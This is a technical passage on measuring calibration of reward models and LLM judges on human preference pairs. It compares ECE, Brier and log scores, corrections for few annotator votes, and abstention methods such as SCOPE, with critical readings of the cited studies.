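Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on preference pairs in *WILDREWARD*. They trained a reward model on about 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, using a language model to infer users' satisfaction from their replies. On the middle difficulty level of the RM-Bench benchmark, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

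Before measuring ECE, Peng and colleagues converted margins into probabilities with Platt scaling, which multiplies each margin by a constant $a$ and adds a constant $b$ before applying the logistic function. They fitted both constants on half the benchmark and computed ECE on the other half. This is a sound way to test how well the margins can be calibrated for that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the original margins were calibrated or that the same constants would work elsewhere. The comparison with ArmoRM is fair only if ArmoRM's margins were treated the same way. The constant $b$ is also awkward for preference pairs, because two responses with equal scores should get 50% each, which requires $b$ to be zero.

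Another of their results is better evidence that the margins carry information. When Peng and colleagues kept only predictions with a margin above 0.2, about half remained, and 87% of those were correct, compared with 77% or 78% overall, depending on the model's size. The discarded half must therefore have been right only about 70% of the time. A model that gave every favourite the same probability couldn't separate its more accurate predictions from the rest.

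Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compared many reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain, so every prompt had one correct response and three incorrect ones. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four responses:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

They pooled all four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten equal bins, and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often those responses were correct. The model with no information about the responses now predicts 25% for each one, and its calibration error is again zero.

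The formula in their appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, without the exponentials. It may be shorthand for already exponentiated rewards. If they used raw rewards, which can be negative, the results would not describe the probabilities the models learned in training.

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. They suggest that safety and staying on topic allow degrees of correctness, while a single mistake can ruin a mathematical answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide to accuracy.

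Accuracy and calibration should correlate somewhat on a benchmark like this. Each prompt has one correct response, so a model with large margins has low ECE only if it is nearly always right. On contested pairs, a model can pick the more popular response every time and still be badly overconfident, so the correlation could be much weaker there.

### Low error on clear pairs

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 seem to contain few contested pairs. On such a benchmark, calibration tests whether about 60% of the responses to which a model assigns 60% are labelled correct. This is a useful check on how well the model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes. But the benchmark contains too few pairs on which people split 60:40 to test whether the model identifies them.

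When a benchmark includes contested pairs, the average can hide large errors on them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs split 95:5 and the other 100 split 60:40. A model that gives 95% to the more popular response in every pair has an expected ECE of about 3.5%, which would look excellent beside most of the published results above. But it overstates that response's popularity by 35 points on every contested pair. Temperature scaling could reduce the ECE to about zero by moving every prediction to 91.5%. The predictions for the contested pairs would still be 31.5 points too high, and those for the 900 clear pairs, which had been exactly right, would now be 3.5 points too low.

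## Scoring rules that favour the true probability

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in that example to about zero but left the predictions for contested pairs more than 30 points too high. The ECE did not reflect these errors because it compares averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. A scoring rule instead scores each prediction using its stated probability and the outcome, then averages the scores.

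A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to assess carefully and report honestly. For reward models, the concern is which predictions score best, rather than honesty, because developers select and train models to score well.

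The study of scoring rules began with weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had disputed how to check forecasts for more than half a century, partly because they couldn't agree on what made a forecast good. The squared-error score is now called the Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the later theory. In 1956, McCarthy characterised the proper rules for events with a finite number of outcomes. Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability theory, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a complete characterisation in the 2007 version of their paper.

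### The Brier score

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, and a model gives it a preference probability of $q$. We ask one random person. With probability $p$ that person picks the first response and the squared error is $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise it is $q^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model's forecast doesn't affect $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. On the 60:40 pair, every forecast has an expected score of at least 0.24. A forecast of 0.45 adds 0.0225 to this and a forecast of 0.99 adds 0.152, which gives the same totals as the earlier table of forecasts.

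This formula lets us compare models without knowing any true vote shares. As *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) points out, $p(1-p)$ cancels when two models predict the same cases. The difference between their Brier scores then estimates how much closer one model's predictions are to the true probabilities, in squared distance.

A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes, it doesn't usually reach zero even under perfect calibration. One of the soft-label reward models that Fang and colleagues trained scored 0.236 on PPE-P, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A perfect model would also score 0.236 if every pair in PPE-P split 62:38.

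Published scores also use two scales. Some researchers add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes and others average them, and *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) notes that the results differ by a factor equal to the number of outcomes. For preference pairs, always answering 50% scores 0.5 if the errors are added and 0.25 if they are averaged.

Squared error may seem an arbitrary choice, but it has a meaning in terms of decisions. Suppose an app replaces its usual answer with a new one whenever the model's probability that a user prefers the new one exceeds a threshold $c$. An unwanted replacement costs $c$, and a missed improvement costs $1-c$. (*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* uses the same costs to decide which credit card complaints to escalate.) If we average the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an unwanted replacement costs

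$$\int_0^q c \, dc = \frac{q^2}{2}$$

and a missed improvement costs $(1-q)^2/2$, so the average cost is half the Brier score. Accuracy considers only the threshold of one half. It can't tell us how well a model would serve a developer who wants 80% support before changing an answer.

### The log score

The log score is the Bradley-Terry training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its expected value is

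$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

and the slope of this expression as $q$ changes is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q < p$ and positive when $q > p$, so the expected score is lowest at $q = p$. The log score is also strictly proper. Its lowest expected value is 0.67 for a 60:40 pair and 0.20 for a 95:5 pair.

A developer who trains a reward model on one random vote per pair is already using a proper scoring rule. Majority labels make the model overconfident, but the loss itself does not cause this.

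Many other scoring rules are proper, and for two outcomes they share a simple geometry. Under the Brier score, a perfect forecaster's expected score plotted against $p$ is the arch $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25. The expected score of a forecaster who always reports the same $q$ is a straight line from $q^2$ at $p = 0$ to $(1-q)^2$ at $p = 1$. This line touches the arch at $p = q$ and lies above it everywhere else, so reporting anything except $p$ gives a worse expected score. Any other smooth arch also defines a proper rule, with its tangent lines giving the expected scores for fixed reports.

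### What a confident error costs

The two scores differ most when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong:

| Probability for the favoured response | Brier, vote agrees | Brier, vote disagrees | Log, vote agrees | Log, vote disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Each extra nine in the probability given to a wrong response, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds 2.3 to the log score, while the Brier score can't exceed 1. When the margin is large, the log score of an error is roughly equal to the margin. If a reward model scores the wrong response 50 points higher than the right one, that pair adds as much to the total log score as 72 pairs on which the model predicts 50%. Under the Brier score, it adds as much as four such pairs. A forecast of exactly 0 for something that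 then happens makes the log score infinite, so *Minimal Superior Penalties* limits its results for the log score to forecasts that give every outcome some probability.

The Brier score's boundedness is useful for preference data because annotators make mistakes. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, one mislabelled pair can dominate the average log score of a model with large margins, but can add at most 1/1,000 to its Brier score. The log score also caused a problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), where a model trained with it as part of the reward learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence.

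A bounded score has the drawback of hardly distinguishing between extreme forecasts. Odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1 are very different claims, but their Brier scores when wrong differ by less than 0.02. The choice of score can also change how imperfect models rank. Suppose the true share is 95%, and one model predicts 90% while another predicts 99%. The 99% forecast, which is closer, ranks higher under the Brier score, with an expected excess over the best score of 0.0016 against 0.0025. The 90% forecast ranks higher under the log score, with an excess of 0.017 against 0.041. Both rules are proper, so a forecast of 95% has the best expected score under each, but propriety doesn't determine how the other forecasts rank.

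This matters less on contested pairs. When $q$ is near $p$, the excess log score is approximately

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

which is about twice the excess Brier score for any true share near one half. The two rules will therefore mostly agree about small errors on such pairs, and robustness to annotators' mistakes is a good reason to prefer the Brier score.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

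In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) has since extended to vote shares. Sort the predictions into groups, so that group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ predictions, all equal to $q_k$. Let $f_k$ be the share of votes for the first response in that group and $\bar f$ the share overall. Then

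$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(q_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Take ten pairs with one vote each. A model gives its favourite 90% on five of them, and four of those five votes agree. It gives its favourite 60% on the other five, and three votes agree. If we count each pair in both orders, we get four groups of five:

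| Prediction | Observed frequency | Squared gap between them | Squared distance of frequency from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The calibration error is the average of the squared gaps, 0.005. The resolution is the average of the last column, 0.05. Counting both orders fixes the overall frequency at one half, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.205.

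Here is how other predictions would score on the same ten votes, for a model with the same favourites:

| Probability for the favourite | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five pairs, 60% on five | 0 | 0.05 | 0.200 |
| 90% on five pairs, 60% on five | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| 70% on every pair | 0 | 0.04 | 0.210 |
| 50% on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 99% on every pair | 0.084 | 0.04 | 0.294 |

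The model that always predicts 70% has an ECE of zero, compared with 5% for the original model, but its lower resolution gives it a worse Brier score.

The same calculation shows that temperature scaling achieved little in the earlier example with 900 clear pairs and 100 contested ones. The model that gave 95% to every favourite had an expected Brier score 0.0123 higher than a perfect model's. Calibration error accounted for only 0.0012 of this, and missing resolution for the remaining 0.0110. Temperature scaling moved every prediction to 91.5%, which removed the calibration error but none of the missing resolution.

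The split needs large groups. If every prediction is different, each forms its own group, and each observed frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution is then at its maximum for any model, and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score. Wider bins avoid this, but the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because predictions within a bin differ. The Brier score itself needs no bins, so it is safer to rank models by that score and use the split to explain the differences.

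### Why blanket hedging loses

On a 60:40 pair, answering 50% scores only 0.01 worse than answering the true share. A proper score favours answers near 50% only for pairs whose true share is near 50%, so a model that answers near 50% on every pair scores worse on the clear ones.

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset split 60:40 and half split 95:5. Predicting the true shares gives an expected Brier score of 0.144. A model that moves both predictions halfway to 50%, to 55% and 72.5%, scores 0.170. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 95:5 pairs, where hedging adds 0.051, compared with 0.0025 on the 60:40 pairs. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, worse than the 0.205 from giving 95% to every favourite.

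Label smoothing, a common form of blanket hedging, makes every hard label slightly less extreme by the same amount, whether or not annotators disagreed. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* measured how well models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement. The correlation was 0.64 when models were trained on annotators' actual vote shares, 0.45 to 0.49 with label smoothing, and 0.49 with ordinary hard labels, so smoothing didn't help the models identify the items on which people disagreed.

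Hedging is harder to detect on a benchmark made up only of contested pairs. If every pair splits 60:40, a model that always says 50% scores 0.01 worse than a perfect model on average, but the difference on any single vote is either 0.09 or −0.11. With one vote per pair, a benchmark would need about 400 pairs for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* uses a paired bootstrap for such comparisons, which repeatedly resamples the cases and recomputes the difference between the two models on the same resampled cases.

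### Scores from a few votes

When a benchmark has several votes per pair, we can compare predictions with the observed vote share. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) notes that the Brier score extends naturally to labels between 0 and 1. But vote shares are noisy when there are few votes, and Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd-Calibrator* that most language datasets provide only three to five annotations per item.

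If $s$ is the observed share among $n$ independent votes, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-s)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The added term doesn't depend on $q$. Halpern and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their ensembles, and conclude that minimising the error against observed shares is still a sound way to find the best-calibrated ensemble. Rankings stay the same on average, provided that all the models are scored on the same pairs and votes.

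The added term inflates the measured error. With four votes on a 60:40 pair, the term is 0.06, so a perfect model appears to miss by about 24 percentage points. The term shrinks as votes increase, so the model would appear to miss by less on the Reddit summaries, which average 7.6 votes per pair, than on MultiPref, which has four.

Benchmark builders can remove this bias if each pair has at least two votes. The average of $s(1-s)$ is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, so subtracting

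$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}$$

from each squared error leaves an unbiased estimate of $(q-p)^2$. Here is the correction for a perfect forecast of 0.60 on a 60:40 pair with four votes:

| Votes for the first response | Chance | Squared error | Correction | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0.3600 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 0.0600 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | −0.0733 |
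| 3 | 34.6% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | −0.0400 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Average | | 0.0600 | 0.0600 | 0 |

Corrected errors can be negative on individual pairs, so only their average is meaningful. The correction also requires independent votes. It would fail on the labels in HelpSteer3, because HelpSteer3 kept the three scores closest to one another and so discarded some of the disagreement. The correction needs at least two votes per pair, because a single vote contains no information about how much people differ.

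The few-votes problem also affects how we should read Halpern and colleagues' experiment, which compared their ensembles with an ideal single model that always votes with the majority. If they computed this model's error from the observed shares, as their formula suggests, it picks whichever response won among the sampled annotators, even when that response won by chance. On a 60:40 pair with four votes, its expected error would be 0.118, compared with 0.22 for a model that always votes for the response the whole population prefers. The ensembles therefore beat a standard that no real all-or-nothing model could reach, so that part of the result is stronger than it looks.

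The log score needs no such correction. It is linear in the label, so its expected value is the same whether the label is a single vote or the share from four or forty votes. However, researchers often subtract the label's entropy to get the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the prediction matches the label. On a 60:40 pair with four votes, a perfect model would have an average KL divergence of 0.15. Noise in the votes again adds this same amount to every model's average.

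For both scores, the best forecast is the label's average value, so it depends on how researchers turn votes into labels. In their hate-speech experiment, Khurana and colleagues applied the softmax function to the vote counts instead of dividing by the number of votes. Softmax gives a label of 73% for both a single vote and a two-to-one split. If an item has only one annotator, no forecast above 73% can be optimal, even if 95% of people would vote the same way.

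### Absolute distance and the median

Some evaluations replace squared error with the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a shared task about annotator disagreement, describes it as intuitive and robust. An error of 20 percentage points counts twice as much as an error of 10, which makes the distance easy to interpret. But it has the same flaw as absolute error against single votes, because the best-scoring forecast is the median of the observed shares, which can be far from the true share.

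Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and three of them vote. All three pick it with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. The observed share is therefore 1 more than half the time, and its median is 1:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.053 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.093 |

The absolute error slightly favours a claim of unanimity. With five voters the median falls to 0.8, which removes the problem for this pair but not for others.

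The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between real systems. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, tested methods for combining classifiers on four datasets of offensive or abusive language, most of which have between three and six annotators per item. The table compares an earlier method, Weak Ensemble Learning (WEL), with a version of their own, EDO-Random:

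| Dataset | Manhattan, WEL | Manhattan, EDO-Random | Brier, WEL | Brier, EDO-Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS | 0.503 | 0.537 | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| HS-Brexit | 0.259 | 0.271 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| MD-Agreement | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.161 | 0.109 |

On all four datasets, WEL has the lower Manhattan distance and EDO-Random has the lower Brier score. The Manhattan gaps on HS-Brexit and MD-Agreement are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of EDO-Random, while all the Brier gaps are larger. The median effect could explain the reversal, but so could a difference in the kind of errors, since squared error penalises a few large misses more than many small ones. We can't tell which without the individual predictions.

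### A one-sided Brier score

Overestimates can be more harmful than underestimates. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. If the estimate is too high, a system may waste effort on a hopeless attempt. The paper therefore reported a "positive" Brier score, which counts only overestimates, alongside the ordinary one.

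For a yes-or-no outcome, the one-sided score is $q^2$ if the event doesn't happen and zero if it does. Its expected value is

$$(1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest at $q = 0$ for every $p$ below 1. If the true chance is 60%, the correct forecast scores 0.144 on average, and a forecast of 0 scores a perfect zero. A model that always reports 0 would top any leaderboard that used this score alone.

Qiao and colleagues avoid this by reporting both scores. Their method is designed to give more weight to lower estimates. Averaged over four benchmarks, it reduced the one-sided score from 0.195 to 0.148 and the ordinary Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. The estimates therefore became more accurate overall, but if both scores are averages over the same predictions, the part of the Brier score due to underestimates rose from about 0.015 to 0.026.

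A one-sided score adds little for preference pairs, because overestimating support for one response means underestimating support for the other. If we count each pair in both orders, the one-sided score is exactly half the ordinary Brier score.

### Hard and soft labels, hard and soft predictions

Halpern and colleagues' appendix arranges the main measures in a grid. A hard prediction names only a winner, while a soft prediction gives a probability:

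| | Hard prediction | Soft prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Accuracy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Soft label | Regret | Brier score |

Binary cross-entropy is the average log score. Regret is the share of people who disagree with the model's pick minus the share who disagree with the best possible pick.

The necklace pair, on which three of four annotators preferred the short answer, shows how much the choice of cell matters. The log score here uses the majority label, and the Brier score uses the observed share of 0.75:

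| Probability for the short answer | Accuracy | Log score | Regret | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.058 |

Accuracy and regret are the same for the last three predictions. The log score ranks 0.99 best, but the Brier score ranks it behind 0.60 and 0.75.

The labels cause this reversal, not the formulas. The log score would also favour 0.75 if we used the vote share as its label. Halpern and colleagues say that any proper loss would work with soft labels. Regret, like the Brier score, looks too high when there are few votes. With four votes on a 60:40 pair, the smaller observed share averages 0.30 instead of 0.40, so even a perfect picker has an apparent regret of 0.10. This excess is also the same for every model.

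A proper score computed on majority labels therefore favours the probability that a label wins the majority, rather than the share of annotators who choose it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* gives this as the reason that a flexible recalibration method, fitted to majority labels, did worse than simple temperature scaling. More data would only bring such a method closer to the wrong probabilities.

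*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) shows the effect in three baseline methods for subjective text classification. Training on soft labels worsened each method's Brier score against the majority label, for example from 0.772 to 0.788. The paper's own method scored worse, at 0.826, which the paper attributes to predictions that follow the annotators' disagreement. That explanation is reasonable, but poor predictions would also raise the score, so testing it requires comparing the predictions with the annotators' votes.

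*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) made such a comparison for classifiers that identify emotions in recorded speech. Models trained on majority labels and on vote shares were almost equally good at naming the most popular emotion, with average recall of 0.731 and 0.736. But measured against the full set of votes, training on vote shares improved the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162. On clips where two emotions tied for first place, it sharply improved both the Brier score and the KL divergence but lowered recall, because recall counts only the emotion selected by the tie-breaking rule as correct.

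## Scores for abstention, ties and confidence bounds

Some systems need a decision instead of a probability. An app might show the better of two answers when one is clearly better, and otherwise declare a tie or ask a person. To score such decisions, a benchmark has to assign values to a right choice, a wrong choice and no choice.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for picking the response that the voter chose and 0 for abstaining, and takes off $t/(1-t)$ points for picking the other response. If a model's pick is right with probability $c$, its expected score for answering is

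$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$, which simplifies to $c > t$. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. On a pair that splits 60:40, picking the more popular response scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it's better to abstain. On a 95:5 pair, the same choice scores 0.8 on average.

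Reward models don't abstain by themselves, but an evaluator can apply the rule to their preference probabilities. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset split 60:40 and half split 95:5, and four models all favour the more popular response or neither:

| Probability for the favourite (60:40 pairs, 95:5 pairs) | Pairs answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 95% | The 95:5 pairs | 0.40 |
| 77.5%, 77.5% | All | 0.10 |
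| 95%, 95% | All | 0.10 |
| 50%, 50% | None | 0 |

The top three models have the same accuracy, but the penalty favours the one that identifies contested pairs. The penalty doesn't distinguish the calibrated model, with 77.5% confidence, from the overconfident one, with 95%, because both models' confidence exceeds the threshold on every pair. The Brier score would distinguish them, since it averages over all thresholds.

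Whether a model should abstain also depends on how the labels are made. A majority label picks the more popular option more often than a single rater would, so if the panel is large enough, a model that knows which option is more popular should answer even when only 60% of people prefer it.

If annotators can vote for a tie, predicting a tie can be wrong, whereas an abstention scores zero whatever the annotators say. An abstention also doesn't show why the model was unsure. Asking a person helps if that person knows something the model doesn't, but it only adds one more vote if people are divided.

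### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction means letting a model decline to answer. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, we rank the cases by the model's confidence and plot the risk as the model answers more of them, starting with the most confident.

In the dataset above, the model whose probabilities match the vote shares has a risk of 5% up to half coverage. The risk rises to 16.7% at three-quarters coverage and 22.5% at full coverage. A model that gives every favourite the same probability provides no basis for choosing which cases to drop, so its expected risk is 22.5% at every coverage level.

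The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so temperature scaling doesn't change it, and a badly overconfident model can have a perfect curve. It is a good test of whether a model's confidence is lowest on the answers it should withhold, but a developer still has to find the confidence level below which the model should abstain.

### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the threshold for accepting a language model's judgment of a pair of responses. The user chooses a maximum error rate α, and the method looks for the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted judgments at or below α.

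To measure confidence, SCOPE runs the judge on each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities for the same response. If the judge gives a response a 90% chance when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%. SCOPE then converts the average into entropy, which is highest when the average is 50% and falls as the average approaches 0% or 100%. The conversion doesn't change how the pairs rank by confidence, so the benefit comes from the averaging.

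SCOPE then uses labelled calibration pairs to set the threshold. With α at 10%, each accepted judgment adds −0.1 to a total if it is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong. A threshold qualifies if the total is −1 or lower. A threshold that accepts 500 calibration pairs therefore qualifies if at most 49 of the judgments are wrong, and one that accepts fewer than 10 pairs can never qualify.

These are the same relative values as in the penalty rule with $t = 0.9$, which deducts nine times as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. But the penalty rule applies to each pair separately, while SCOPE limits the average error rate over all accepted pairs. In the half-and-half dataset, a judge that had access to the vote shares would be wrong on only 5% of the clear pairs. If its scores varied enough to separate the contested pairs from one another, it could also accept about one in six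 of those before the average error rate reached 10%, although 40% of those judgments would be wrong.

Badshah and colleagues state that this procedure guarantees that the expected number of accepted errors is at most α times the expected number of accepted judgments. They assume that the calibration and test pairs are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the combined set is equally likely. Random draws from a single source satisfy this assumption.

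Exchangeability isn't enough, however. The proof assumes the threshold stays the same when the test pair is swapped with a calibration pair, but SCOPE chooses the threshold from the calibration pairs alone. Consider a judge that is wrong 20% of the time and whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. No threshold can bring its error below 20%, so with α at 10% it should always abstain. But there is an 11% chance that its ten most confident calibration judgments are all right, which is enough for SCOPE to set a threshold and accept new judgments that are wrong 20% of the time.

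The experiments are better evidence that the method works when confidence is informative. Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, used half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With α at 10%, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case below:

| Judge | MT-Bench: error with no abstention | MT-Bench: SCOPE coverage | RewardBench: error with no abstention | RewardBench: SCOPE coverage | Chatbot Arena: error with no abstention | Chatbot Arena: SCOPE coverage |
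|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% | 24.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 14% to 17% on MT-Bench even after averaging across the two response orders. SCOPE can work despite this because it needs only a useful ranking and some labelled pairs. About 200 labelled pairs gave nearly the same coverage as 1,000.

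A simpler baseline, which set the threshold without the safety margin of −1, accepted only 10.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's judgments on MT-Bench and still had an error rate of 11.6%. But it also used the judge's probability from one ordering of each pair, so the comparison doesn't show how much SCOPE gained from its calibration rule and how much from judging each pair in both orders.

Skywork-Critic, a judge built specifically for comparing responses, had an average error of 9.8% on MT-Bench, just below the 10% limit. The standard deviation across splits was 2.3 percentage points, so many individual runs must have exceeded the limit. A developer who calibrates only once could get one of those runs.

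The threshold also doesn't transfer reliably. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench and tested it on Chatbot Arena, 20.3% of accepted judgments were wrong. In the other direction only 3.8% were wrong, but fewer judgments were accepted than the limit allowed.

The SCOPE paper excluded ties from all the benchmarks, so its results don't show whether SCOPE abstains when people consider two responses equal. If people split 60:40 on a pair and the label is a single person's vote, even a perfect judge will disagree with the label 40% of the time, so it can't reliably meet a 10% error limit on such pairs. SCOPE's abstentions therefore reflect both the judge's limitations and disagreement among people.

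### Abstaining when a model departs from the crowd

Khurana and colleagues' Crowd-Calibrator uses an estimate of human disagreement to decide when a classifier should abstain. The classifier is trained on majority labels, and a separate model predicts how annotators would vote. The classifier abstains if its label probabilities are far from the predicted vote shares. For example, a classifier that gives a label 95% probability would be 35 points away from a predicted 60:40 split in favor of that label.

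If abstention depended only on the distance between the two distributions, the classifier would still answer when both are near 50:50, because the distance would be small. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested a version that adds the classifier's entropy to the distance, so that the classifier abstains more often when its prediction is uncertain.

Khurana and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and on whether one sentence follows from another, but not on preference pairs. For the sentence task, they trained the crowd model on items with 100 annotations each. At 90% accuracy, the classifier could answer 36% of 312 test items using distance plus entropy, compared with 8% using its own confidence. For hate speech, they estimated the crowd from models of individual annotators. The method did about as well as ordinary confidence on the main test set and better on three other datasets.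 However, for each of those three, they reported the group of annotators that worked best, which probably overstates the improvement.

If an estimate of the crowd's vote share is good enough for deciding when to abstain, it may also be good enough to use as the prediction. A preference benchmark could then score that estimate directly. Abstention would still be useful where an application needs a single answer.

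### Equally good answers in RewardBench 2

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) tests reward models on prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring "red" over "green".

The score is a weighted combination of two tests. One checks that all the correct answers score higher than all the incorrect ones. The other checks that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Here are three possible sets of rewards, with the gap measured from the lowest correct answer to the incorrect one:

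| Red | Green | Blue | Brown (incorrect) | Correct answers all ahead? | Gap to incorrect | Spread among correct | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 | Yes | 2.6 | 0.4 | Pass |
| 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes | 1.0 | 6.0 | Fail |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Yes | 3.0 | 2.0 | Pass |

Ordinary accuracy would treat all three sets the same, so the margin test adds information. But the third set passes even though its margin of 2 between red and blue implies that 88% of people prefer "red". Multiplying its rewards by ten raises that to almost 100%, and the set still passes because the gap and the spread grow by the same factor. Malik and colleagues describe the domain as a test of whether models are well calibrated between valid answers, but it compares margins with one another and doesn't check any probability against votes.

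Among the leading models in the 2025 results, Ties scores ranged from about 61 to 88. A reward model built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 88.3, compared with 76.4 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 67.2 on Ties, below its overall average of 75.4.

None of this tests pairs on which people's preferences differ. Few people care whether an answer names red or green as a colour of the rainbow, but a user who wants a short necklace answer may strongly dislike a long one. A reward model could score all the rainbow colours equally and still give the short answer a 99% chance of being preferred. The Ties score would not reveal this mistake because neither necklace answer is incorrect.

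### Confidence intervals on rewards

A small margin can mean that a reward model predicts divided votes or that its prediction is uncertain. *RewardUQ* evaluates models that output this second kind of uncertainty separately. They give each response a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$. A larger $\beta$ widens the interval.

Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 ± 0.5 and B has 1.0 ± 0.7. The central margin of 1.0 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The upper bound on that chance is 90%, from a margin of 2.2 between the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's. The lower bound is 45%, from a margin of −0.2 between the bottom of A's interval and the top of B's.

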